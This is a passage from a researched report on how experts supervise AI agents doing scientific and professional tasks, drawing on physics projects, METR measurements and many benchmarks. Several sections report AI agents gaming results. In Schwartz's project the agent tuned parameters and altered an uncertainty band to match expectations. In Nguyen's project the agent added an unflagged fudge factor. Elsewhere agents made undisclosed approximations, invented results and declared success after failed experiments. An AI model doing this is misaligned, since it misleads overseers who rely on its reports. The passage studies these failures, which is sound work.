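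The formula also provides a check on the assumption that steps are independent. For Opus 4.6, it predicts 81% success on a one-hour task. If a four-hour task were four independent one-hour tasks, the model would succeed about 44% of the time, but the formula predicts 66%. Part of the reason may be that agents recover from mistakes. Another reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model that has managed the first hour is probably working on a task that suits it.

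METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome-consistency score for these tasks would be at least two-thirds, because tasks with uniform results score 1. Trying again can help only on the tasks with mixed results. A supervisor who repeats the same kind of job can learn a good deal from earlier results.

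Long horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, when METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its updates stop there and do not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so these horizons are little direct evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

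Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. It falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. The times people took on the tasks are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. The same correction would raise the 80% horizon slightly.

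The trend is clearer than any single value. For models released since 2023, METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 131 days. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, so the large gap between the two has persisted across models. Experts can expect to hand over longer tasks each year, but the tasks a model completes dependably will probably remain much shorter than those it completes half the time.

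METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. The human times come from people with no background in the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, so a job that an engineer expects to finish in two hours may count as a much longer task on METR's scale. METR found similar trends in other fields but quite different horizons, so the figures do not carry over to structural design or chemistry.

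### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

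In the October figures, success falls with task length at about the rate METR's curve suggests. On that curve, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Between OpenAI's two groups, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.6. The agreement may be partly luck, since in March the odds fell by a factor of two. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

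As with the freelance projects, the kind of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter on average, which would explain some of this gap. But at the rate success fell with task length in October, length alone would explain the whole gap only if the coding tasks took more than ten times as long.

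OpenAI's figures count only tasks that agents finished without human help. In OpenAI's September report, described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

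## What expert supervisors corrected in four research projects

Four accounts of research with AI agents describe which errors people found, how they found them and what they told the agent next, details that a count of interventions leaves out. The two physicists who supervised their agents ended up with work they could use, while the two teams that left theirs mostly alone got one accepted paper out of six attempts.

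### A particle-physics calculation

Schwartz compared Claude Opus 4.5 to a second-year graduate student after a project in the last two weeks of December 2025. He chose the kind of problem he would give such a student, with established methods and a clear end point, and was confident he could solve it himself. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value occurs, but the usual approximations give nonsense near a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there.

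He first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then set out to coach Claude through the work under rules that let him type instructions but not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could use calculations from GPT and Gemini if he had also obtained them through text prompts.

Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and the merged version had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude went through the stages in about two and a half hours, writing up each task in its own file, while Schwartz mostly acted as a project manager. When Claude said it was ready for the second stage, for example, he had to point out that it had done only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

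By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and the theory matched the simulations. When Schwartz read it closely, he questioned a ln(3) term that seemed off, and Claude conceded that it had been masking a problem. He then found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors.

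One plot was supposed to show the prediction's uncertainty as a band around the curve. The standard method is to vary three groups of settings in the calculation and see how far the curve moves. Claude left out one group because it decided that group moved the curve too far, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped, and the correct plot that eventually replaced it looks similar, so he could not have found the problem by looking at the plot.

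The most serious error was at the start of the derivation. The paper rests on a factorisation formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to work out the problem, then told Claude in two sentences that its "collinear sector" was wrong and that it had to derive a new function for that sector from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated the quantities involved.

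Claude also could not check its results unaided, so Schwartz had to name the standard cross-checks. For example, the prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that the calculation introduces, and in certain limits it must reproduce simpler results. Claude ran each check in about five minutes, even when the instruction was brief, and each check exposed bugs. Schwartz thinks a student who did not know the checks might take two weeks over each. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. GPT solved the hardest integral, but in a few places all three models missed terms.

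Getting the results right took about a week. The paper came out on 5 January 2026, after 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He calls this a tenfold acceleration of his own research, which is near the top of the roughly six- to elevenfold range his estimates imply. In *The final few feet*, Duraisamy says he checked with physicist colleagues that the project was more than a toy demonstration. In his reading, Claude came close to the goal by itself, but finishing took hours of expert verification that no agent could yet do.

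### A cosmology program with known answers

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project that, unlike Schwartz's, had a finished calculation to compare Claude's with. Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, wanted a new version of CLASS-PT, an established program that predicts how galaxies cluster. In spring 2026, over 12 working days and 57 sessions, he supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus models. The project produced about 2,100 lines of code, whose output agrees with CLASS-PT's to within about 1%.

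The agent tested every function against CLASS-PT's output. It also kept a log of what it had tried, which it could read in later sessions. Nguyen's rules banned "fudge factors", numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

Nguyen logged 15 issues. By his count, the agent solved ten alone, solved two faster with his help, and needed his judgement for three. The ten were mostly errors of transcription or convention, such as storing a matrix by rows where the original stores it by columns. When a test showed a discrepancy, the agent compared intermediate values with the original's until it found the source. In the two cases that Nguyen sped up, he noticed that the results had the right shape but the wrong magnitude.

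After about 24 sessions, the predictions for the galaxies' actual positions were accurate to within 1%. But surveys infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us. The program therefore had to predict six more spectra that include the resulting distortion, and these predictions were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, adding terms and comparing its matrices with the original's, but each change that improved one spectrum made another worse.

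No adjustment of this kind could have worked. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the distribution of galaxies, and large-scale motions of matter have since blurred it. The agent's design assumed that the blurring is the same in every direction. In redshift surveys, it depends on the angle to the line of sight:

Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Here Σ² is the strength of the blurring, μ is the cosine of the angle, f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two σ² terms measure the motions of matter. Σ² is σ_v² across the line of sight (μ = 0) and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it (μ = 1). The second value is nearly three times the first when f is about 0.7, which is typical for the epoch Nguyen tested. The agent's design used matrices calculated in advance for each spectrum, which cannot represent this dependence on angle exactly.

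Nguyen first tried a hint with no physics in it. He told the agent that its design might be wrong and asked it to stop tuning coefficients and reconsider whether the design could represent the target physics. The agent reaffirmed the design and continued tuning. Then he told it that the blurring depends on direction, and proposed calculating the spectrum at a series of angles and combining the results numerically. The agent implemented this in one session. The errors fell to 1–2%, and four of the six spectra were immediately within 1%.

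The agent already had the information it needed, because in its first sessions it had surveyed the CLASS-PT code, unprompted, and found two versions of the calculation, one with uniform blurring and one without. It picked the simpler version, which was reasonable at the time, but did not revisit that choice when the tests kept failing. Nguyen can't be sure that the agent needed the physics, because he never tried just pointing it to the other version. The 33 sessions also partly reflect his decision to stay hands-off. He now recommends that a person step in after five to ten sessions without progress, which he thinks would have caught the problem at around session 30.

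After the redesign, two of the program's nine spectra were still 1–2% off in places. The agent added a factor, α, to one of the formulas, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1%. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change. It treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula, so it did not flag α as a breach of the rule against fudge factors.

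Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that α had no derivation and did not appear in CLASS-PT. Setting α to zero pushed other errors above 1%, which suggested that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was the old assumption of uniform blurring, which was still in this part of the program. Correcting it took three lines of code, and all nine spectra then passed without a tuned number. The episode lasted 50 minutes.

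According to Nguyen, the factor would have given wrong predictions for any universe whose parameters differ from those used in the tuning. His abstract lists tests at several sets of parameters among the practices that proved critical. But he acknowledges in the text that such tests were in place from the start and did not catch the factor, which came to light through his question.

The count of 15 issues is partly a judgement. In the appendix, the ten that the agent handled alone include the introduction of α itself, and Nguyen says that a total of 13 or 14 would be equally defensible. The log did not record who proposed each fix, so he relied on memory and had the agent review the result. His main conclusion is that the rules of supervision mattered more than the model's ability. This is hard to establish from one project in which he varied neither the rules nor the supervisor.

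### Four attempts with little supervision

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026), Trehan and Chopra of the research lab Lossfunk tested how far models could get with minimal help. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas for machine-learning research, planned the experiments and evaluated the results. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the programs and the papers. Trehan and Chopra pursued four ideas, three of which failed before a paper was written. They sorted the problems into six types.

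| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on defaults from training data | The agent kept returning to an abandoned software library for the card game Hanabi, despite instructions to use another |
| Drifting from the plan under pressure | When training ran too slowly, the agent replaced the planning method under study with a simpler, standard one |
| Losing track over long tasks | The agent made up new settings instead of looking up those in the plan |
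| Overexcitement | Reports declared success after failed experiments, and drafts described ordinary work as the first of its kind |
| Too little domain knowledge | The agent went on to test a new method against a baseline that performed 95% below its published level |
| Weak scientific taste | The agent tested a method for avoiding disasters in a game so easy that the existing method avoided them too |

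In one of the failed projects, such errors built on each other. The idea was to train a program to predict its surroundings, with a new way of measuring how good its predictions were. The agent rebuilt a published program in other software and accidentally fed it rewards of zero, so part of it had nothing to learn from. Another line of code cut off the learning signal from the new measure. The experiment still ran and produced measurements, but they were meaningless.

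The evaluating agent caught several of these problems after the experiments had run, including the substituted planning method, the easy game and the poor baseline. Before the experiments, Trehan and Chopra had shown the planning idea to outside researchers, who warned that it would take a lot of computing power. The agents never addressed the warning, and their plan assumed that six hours on one graphics processor would be enough.

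The project that succeeded was about "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The agents proposed to detect them by giving a model the same prompt several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The method missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. One of the agents then changed the research question to why the method had failed. It failed mainly because well-trained models refuse in almost identical words, so their answers vary very little.

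The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer rated it a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra credit AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. After the other ideas ran into trouble, they chose this one because it looked feasible. They also had to point out faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results, and tone down the claims in the draft.

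The six failure types come from reading the agents' work without any systematic count, so the list doesn't show how common each one is. All the models involved date from 2025.

### Two questions that experts had already studied

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Experts had already spent months on these questions, but the original findings were not yet public, so the agents could not look them up. The papers' authors graded each result as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

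Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credit for graphics processors and access to the web. Nobody advised it on the research. The team intervened only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

In one project, the agent investigated whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its internal parameters, which would let people measure and control each trait separately. It chose five traits, including formality, cheerfulness and verbosity. It trained models on text that showed each trait, then measured the effect mainly by counting words typical of the trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of the original paper, objected that this was potentially circular, since a model trained on certain words will use them more. He also saw no principled reason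 for the choice of traits. He gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6, a rejection.

The second agent had to design an alarm for a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given, and the alarm was meant to detect this from the model's internal workings. The agent tried several internal signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto knew from his own work that the agent was right about these signals, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap" because a few failures do not rule out every other signal.

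The agent also proposed an alarm that does not use the model's internals. Viet Nguyen thought it largely repeated earlier work. The alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificially altered data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. He gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing setups. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures to five causes: the agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design, failed to abandon dead ends, used time and money poorly, and increasingly neglected instructions.

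According to the logs, both agents settled on an approach early. The agent working on personality traits planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some positive results. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed its approach again, although it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

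Each agent could also ask a separate AI reviewer for comments on its draft. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also co-authored the original paper on the alarm. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The design may also have encouraged the negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had no answer.

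The team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, whereas Opus 4.8 had spent too little. But it found and used a real dataset, while Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research.

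### What made a correction work

In both physics projects, finding the main error took much longer than explaining it. Schwartz spent hours finding a fault he could describe in two sentences, and Nguyen got the redesign he needed by supplying one physical concept. The agents fixed each problem quickly once the supervisor had named it. A supervisor who plans time only for writing instructions will therefore set aside too little, because most of the work is reading and diagnosis.

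General criticism helped much less. Nguyen's request to reconsider the design had no effect, and Opus 4.8 responded to real objections by adding caveats. Schwartz had some success telling Claude to check again until it found nothing new, but these checks did not catch the wrong factorisation formula.

The altered uncertainty band and the factor of 0.27 are similar errors. In both cases the agent changed its output to match the expected result without finding out why the two differed. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific teams that include AI agents, describes an earlier example in which an expert used GPT-5 to model how a fusion reaction spreads through its fuel. He had to point out when the output was only noise, and to reject coarse approximations that GPT-5 had substituted for full calculations without saying so.

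By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the experiments failed. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The difference may be that Opus 4.8 is more honest than the earlier models, or that these agents had no expected answer to match.

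The successful projects had closer supervision than the failed ones, but they also had better-defined problems, so comparing them can't show how much the supervision helped. Schwartz picked a problem he could have solved himself, and Nguyen had a working program to compare with, while Kirgis and colleagues asked questions where part of the job was to decide what would count as a good answer. Schwartz came closest to testing the effect of supervision, since the leading models had all failed when he gave them his whole problem in a single prompt. But the attempt he coached also had a detailed plan, help from other models and two weeks of work, so even that comparison can't show how much of the success was due to his expertise.

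The two physicists were also judging their own contributions. Nguyen reports no case in which his intuition was worse than the agent's, but he intervened only when the agent was stuck, so he had little chance of seeing one. An expert who steers a model away from a good approach may never learn that it would have worked.

### Results with less correction

Other work suggests that some of these corrections are already less necessary. Anthropic (2026) contrasts Schwartz's project with one that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to study gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The human authors set up the problem and worked out formulas for small numbers of gluons by hand, which quickly became more complicated as the number grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which was the project's main result. Another version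 of GPT-5.2 then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

The clearest improvement is in calculations with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics whose solutions had never been published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that each problem takes top people in the field about a day. In preliminary results presented in September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of the problems. The paper published in October reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Schwartz's project required a derivation, simulations and a paper as well as an answer, so these results don't show that GPT-6 Astra could have done it alone. But they do make his verdict on Opus 4.5 a poor guide to what a late-2026 model can calculate.

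In a longer project from November 2026, the researchers mostly set limits and gave permission. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, used ChatGPT and Codex to repeat a published simulation study of a planned particle collider. They told the agent not to use the published results as a target or rescale its own results to match a known answer. They also required it to record anything unclear in the original paper instead of guessing. The agent's results were within about 2% of the four published values.

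The agent also traced several unexpected results to their causes. When the masses of muon pairs shifted, for example, it found that one program converted the muon's mass differently when importing the data. Gao and colleagues then asked the open question of whether the detector distorts the quantity they were measuring and, if so, why. The agent found that the largest part of the distortion came from a rule that discards muons with too much other activity nearby. This rule removed more muons at some angles than at others.

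The humans approved changes to the main analysis, judged whether the agent's proposed checks made physical sense, and decided which claims to publish. Gao and colleagues list only the major interventions, so they may have made many smaller corrections. They did not record how much time people spent and claim no speed-up. The agent was told not to look up the published values, but nothing else prevented it from doing so. Still, in this project, which had rules against guessing and tuning from the beginning, the agent did the kind of diagnosis that Nguyen had to do himself.

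AI agents still do less well at open-ended research. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody calibrated these ratings against human decisions. The physicist John Sous wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* (September 2026) that agents working on a research project still drift, forget what they have already established, and often struggle to choose the next step even when they can carry it out.

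*FrontierPhysics* (November 2026), a benchmark of complete physics research projects, breaks down the failures of GPT-6 Astra. In some cases, the AI grader had marked correct work as wrong. In others, the agent missed important papers, or understood the task but presented its work badly. It also made subtle mistakes in formulas and theory, as Opus 4.5 had for Schwartz. In one case, it overlooked a mechanism that a specialist in atomic physics would naturally have considered.

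## The kinds of domain knowledge models lack

When a specialist corrects a model, the missing knowledge may be as small as a client's preferred file format or as large as the realisation that the whole method is wrong. The remedy depends on which it was. For the engineer with the culvert, it could be any of six kinds:

- Field conventions are the choices a profession has settled on where several would be defensible. The drainage authority wants its own rainfall tables, with a fixed allowance for climate change, instead of the textbook formula.
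- Local context consists of facts about this particular job, such as the larger pipe that the client installed upstream last year.
- Tacit practical knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. The engineer can tell from the banks of a stream that branches will block a narrow pipe.
- Knowledge of checks means knowing which tests a result must pass. She compares the calculated flow with the marks that past floods left on a bridge.
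- Knowing when an approach cannot work: she sees that a formula for small catchments will fail on a large one, whatever numbers go into it.
- Judgement about what is worth pursuing: she asks whether the road should cross the stream there at all.

### Missing facts and missing judgement

Giving the model the relevant information and repeating the task can show whether it lacked a fact or judgement. If the error goes away, the model lacked a fact, and a better brief, a database or a search can prevent the same error next time. If the model had everything it needed and still chose wrongly, it lacked judgement, and more documents may not help. Conventions and local context are mostly facts, while dropping a doomed approach and choosing a good question are mostly judgement. Practical know-how and checks fall in between, since people can write down some of them.

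In laboratory chemistry, search can supply procedures that a model lacks. For *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, Smith (2025) interviewed Gabe Gomes and Robert MacKnight, two chemical engineers at Carnegie Mellon University. Gomes's group built Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Gomes and MacKnight said that a model working only from its training may invent a procedure for making a compound or give an outdated one, and that a wrong procedure can mean mixing incompatible chemicals. A model connected to the current literature, chemical databases and specialised software can look the procedure up. They gave no error rates, so the interview doesn't show how many errors this prevents.

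Search also depends on knowing what to look for. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks from companies' day-to-day operations. In technology research, imprecise retrieval accounted for about 35% of the problems, invented facts for about 30%, and a bias towards good news for about 10%. No model reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent start-up failure. The information was available online, but an ordinary search mostly brings up success stories. An analyst who assesses companies for a living would know to search for bad news.

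### Field conventions

Training text contains many conventions, often unlabeled by country, regulator or firm. Without other guidance, a model will probably use the one that appears most often. The result is correct by some standard, so a reader from outside the field has little reason to doubt it.

Accounting is full of such choices. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic-language and Islamic finance, analyzes the accounting questions that GPT-5 got wrong. Two Arabic-speaking annotators with financial backgrounds agreed on a cause for each error, attributing 39% to a misunderstood concept, 31% to confusion between related concepts, and only 20% to calculation. Sometimes GPT-5 had the right intermediate figures but applied the wrong accounting standard. In 15% of the errors, it reached the right answer, then made up a rule to justify switching to a wrong one. "Misunderstood concept" covers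 more than conventions, but the breakdown suggests that a reviewer who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss most of the errors.

Agents that do whole accounting jobs fail in a similar way. In *APEX-Accounting* (July 2026), agents had to find the relevant files, read them and carry an analysis through to closing the books. The best models often found the right inputs but used the wrong basis for a figure, reasoned incorrectly about authorisation, or lost a correct intermediate result before the final answer. Errors in operating the software were not widespread. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts.

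A firm can write down its conventions for agents to follow. In *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), every agent received a file of "house standards" like a firm's internal guidelines, which specified, for example, whether to show costs as negative numbers. Each of the 101 tasks involved building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. To pass, a spreadsheet had to have every answer right and meet nearly all of more than 100 quality criteria. The best of over 20 agents passed 16% of the tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, agents got all the answers right less than 60% of the time.

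Poeltl and colleagues trace most of the numerical errors to misread instructions or a lack of professional judgement. For instance, one agent compared an actual gross profit that included other operating income with a budgeted gross profit that excluded it. A style guide is unlikely to include a rule against this, because accountants take for granted that both sides of a comparison must contain the same items.

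Some conventions are built into software. One of the tasks is to estimate what a company will be worth on 20 July 2027. Excel's present value function, applied to the task's cash flows, gives the value on 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the answer would be about 5% too low but would look reasonable.

### Local context

Training on public text can't give a model information that is private, newer than the training data, or never written down, such as what a client decided last month. Junior colleagues also lack this information when they start, but they hear much of it in meetings.

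Patwardhan and colleagues tested how GPT-5 performs when requests give less context. They shortened GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and details of the format. Experts graded GPT-5's deliverables as before and rated them lower than those from the full requests. GPT-5 struggled in particular to work out the missing context for itself.

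The experiment does not show which of the omissions made the results worse. A model could still find the data by searching the files if it wasn't told where they were, but it had to use its own judgement when it wasn't told how to approach the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues also used an earlier version of the task set, so the results are not comparable with GDPval's main scores.

They had shortened complete requests, whereas *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) started with requests that engineers had written themselves. Practitioners submitted eight finished projects in building engineering, such as energy forecasts and control schedules, and described each task as clearly as they could, as if assigning it to a colleague. A language model then questioned them about anything vague or missing until seven points were clear, including the objective, the units of the data, the software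 and the required files.

Six Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted both versions. Their average score rose from 27 out of 100 with the original requests to 75 with the clarified ones, and their success rate rose from 5% of runs to 76%. The engineers' results averaged 84, though the projects took them 8 to 160 hours and the agents took about nine minutes.

The sample was only eight projects, and the clarified requests also explained how the work would be scored. An agent that saved a sound forecast in the wrong format could lose points that a human reader would have given it, so part of the increase reflects the scoring and not the engineering. Still, these engineers thought they had been clear, and they supplied most of the missing information when a model asked them questions. A supervisor can find similar gaps by having the agent question her before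 it starts.

Giving an agent access to the company's files is less dependable. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), agents in a simulated workplace had to notice for themselves what needed doing. In one set of runs they missed 907 tasks, typically a single request among several, and 732 of these fell on days when the agent had found other tasks for the same person. When agents did act, they sometimes left people off a message, replied on the wrong channel or updated an old document when someone had asked for a new one, even though they had access to the information needed to get these tasks right.

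Some constraints are not written down. For example, a buyer knows without being told that the cheapest supplier is no use if the parts arrive after the factory has stopped. The procurement agents in *AlphaEval* met the goals stated in the request but broke implicit constraints. They also optimised each component separately and overlooked how the components affected one another.

### Tacit practical knowledge

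A model trained on text can learn only what people have written and what it can infer from that. Practitioners leave out much of what they know, either because it seems too obvious to mention or because they can recognise a problem without being able to say how. Researchers can hardly measure this gap directly, because a test needs a written answer and know-how is no longer tacit once someone writes it down, so the evidence is indirect.

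Once the requests in Buildrix were clear, Jiang and colleagues asked the engineers to write down anything else that might help, such as recommended procedures, common mistakes and scripts. These additions did not consistently improve the agents' work and sometimes made it worse. Jiang and colleagues cite conflicting results from other benchmarks. Written guidance raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% on SkillsBench, which covers eight domains, but on a software benchmark 92 of the 98 pieces tested had no statistically significant effect.

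In *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)*, Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian (2026) argue that experts get more out of models than novices because of habits they apply without thinking, such as verifying intermediate results and recognising when a task is beyond the model. They developed a procedure for turning these habits into written specifications and used it in a NASA project to design an agent that searches the agency's catalogue of Earth-science data. The agent did slightly better than one with the same model and tools but no such specifications. Its first result was correct for 71.7% of 621 machine-written queries, compared with 69.1%, a difference of about 16 queries. On 43 queries written by experts, its first five results contained 27.2% of the right datasets, compared with 20.2%.

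These modest effects have two plausible explanations. Models may already have learned most of what experts can put into words, because manuals and forums contain so much of it. Or the experts' notes may leave out the knowledge that would help most. Models would still lack much more under the second explanation than under the first, and none of these experiments can distinguish between the two.

A junior colleague would pick up the rest on the job. Epoch AI tested whether models can do anything similar by having them repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. It wanted a fairly obscure game so that models would not know it from training, and argued that working something out from scratch is much the same activity in a game as in a new job. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence of models learning from experience. Playing a board game is very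 different from designing drainage, but an engineer should not assume that an agent's tenth culvert design will be better than its first unless she has improved its instructions.

### Which checks a result must pass

Papers and textbooks mostly present results that passed checks, and often leave out the routine checks themselves. A model may therefore be able to explain a standard check but not run it unless asked. Schwartz had to tell Claude which cross-checks to run on his calculation, though Claude ran each one within minutes.

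Engineering software catches some errors automatically, but not all. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) examined agents that build parts in computer-aided design (CAD) programs. Of 151 failed attempts, 95 never produced a valid solid, which is hard to overlook. The other 56 produced valid geometry that did not match the design. Most of these had internal features that were missing or the wrong size, such as a counterbore (the widened top of a hole that holds a bolt head) with the wrong depth. Someone who looks at the part only from the outside may not notice the error.

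Models also make errors in mechanics when they write simulations. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on building simulations of mechanical systems. Coding errors did not dominate, and the researchers could clearly distinguish them from errors in the mechanics. Better programming alone would therefore leave many of the failures, and a simulation that runs smoothly may still represent the system incorrectly.

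Practising engineers learn where errors tend to occur. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested agents in professional engineering software. One drawing lost its scale when an agent imported it into another program, and one agent defined a load as a pressure where the task required a force. An engineer who has seen an import go wrong will check later ones by measuring a known length. Agents scored only 11% as high on tasks that required passing work between programs as on tasks within a single program. In 94% of failures in the main evaluation, the agent either declared the work complete without detecting its errors or ran out of turns.

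Once someone has built the checks into a program, the model no longer needs to know them. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) compared the same agents designing structures with and without an external verifier. Without it, 56.8% of the designs complied with the design code. When the verifier checked each design and the agents could revise it, 98.6% complied. This works because design codes set explicit limits. A structure can meet every limit and still be awkward to build or hard to maintain, and an engineer has to know to look for those problems.

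### When an approach cannot work

Nguyen's agent spent 33 sessions tuning a design that could not represent the physics. Published papers contain little that would help avoid this mistake, because researchers write up the approach that worked and rarely describe the weeks they spent on ones that failed. Someone who has read every paper in a field may therefore still know little about its dead ends.

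Researchers have to tell a real failure from bad luck to abandon an idea at the right time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how models and human experts directed experiments on the same machine-learning problems. Training a model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. The most successful experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment this way. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in one experiment and seldom dropped an idea partway through unless the software had a bug.

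Agents can also abandon good ideas too early, so giving up sooner is not always the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to develop a better method for training language models. Fable 5.1 tried to implement Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It abandoned the attempt after several negative experiments, even though Epoch AI had chosen SDPO as its standard because the method works.

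More deliberate planning may help. Jaffe and Sherburn changed their software so that Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with computing time, at 53% higher total cost, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. A supervisor can easily ask for stopping conditions in the brief, which would at least give her an agreed point at which to step in.

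### Which questions and experiments are worth pursuing

Text records which research succeeded, but seldom what else the researchers could have done with the same time. This makes it hard for models to learn good judgement about where to direct effort, and many people think this "research taste" will be the last thing models acquire. Two results from October 2026 appear to conflict on how much progress models have made towards it.

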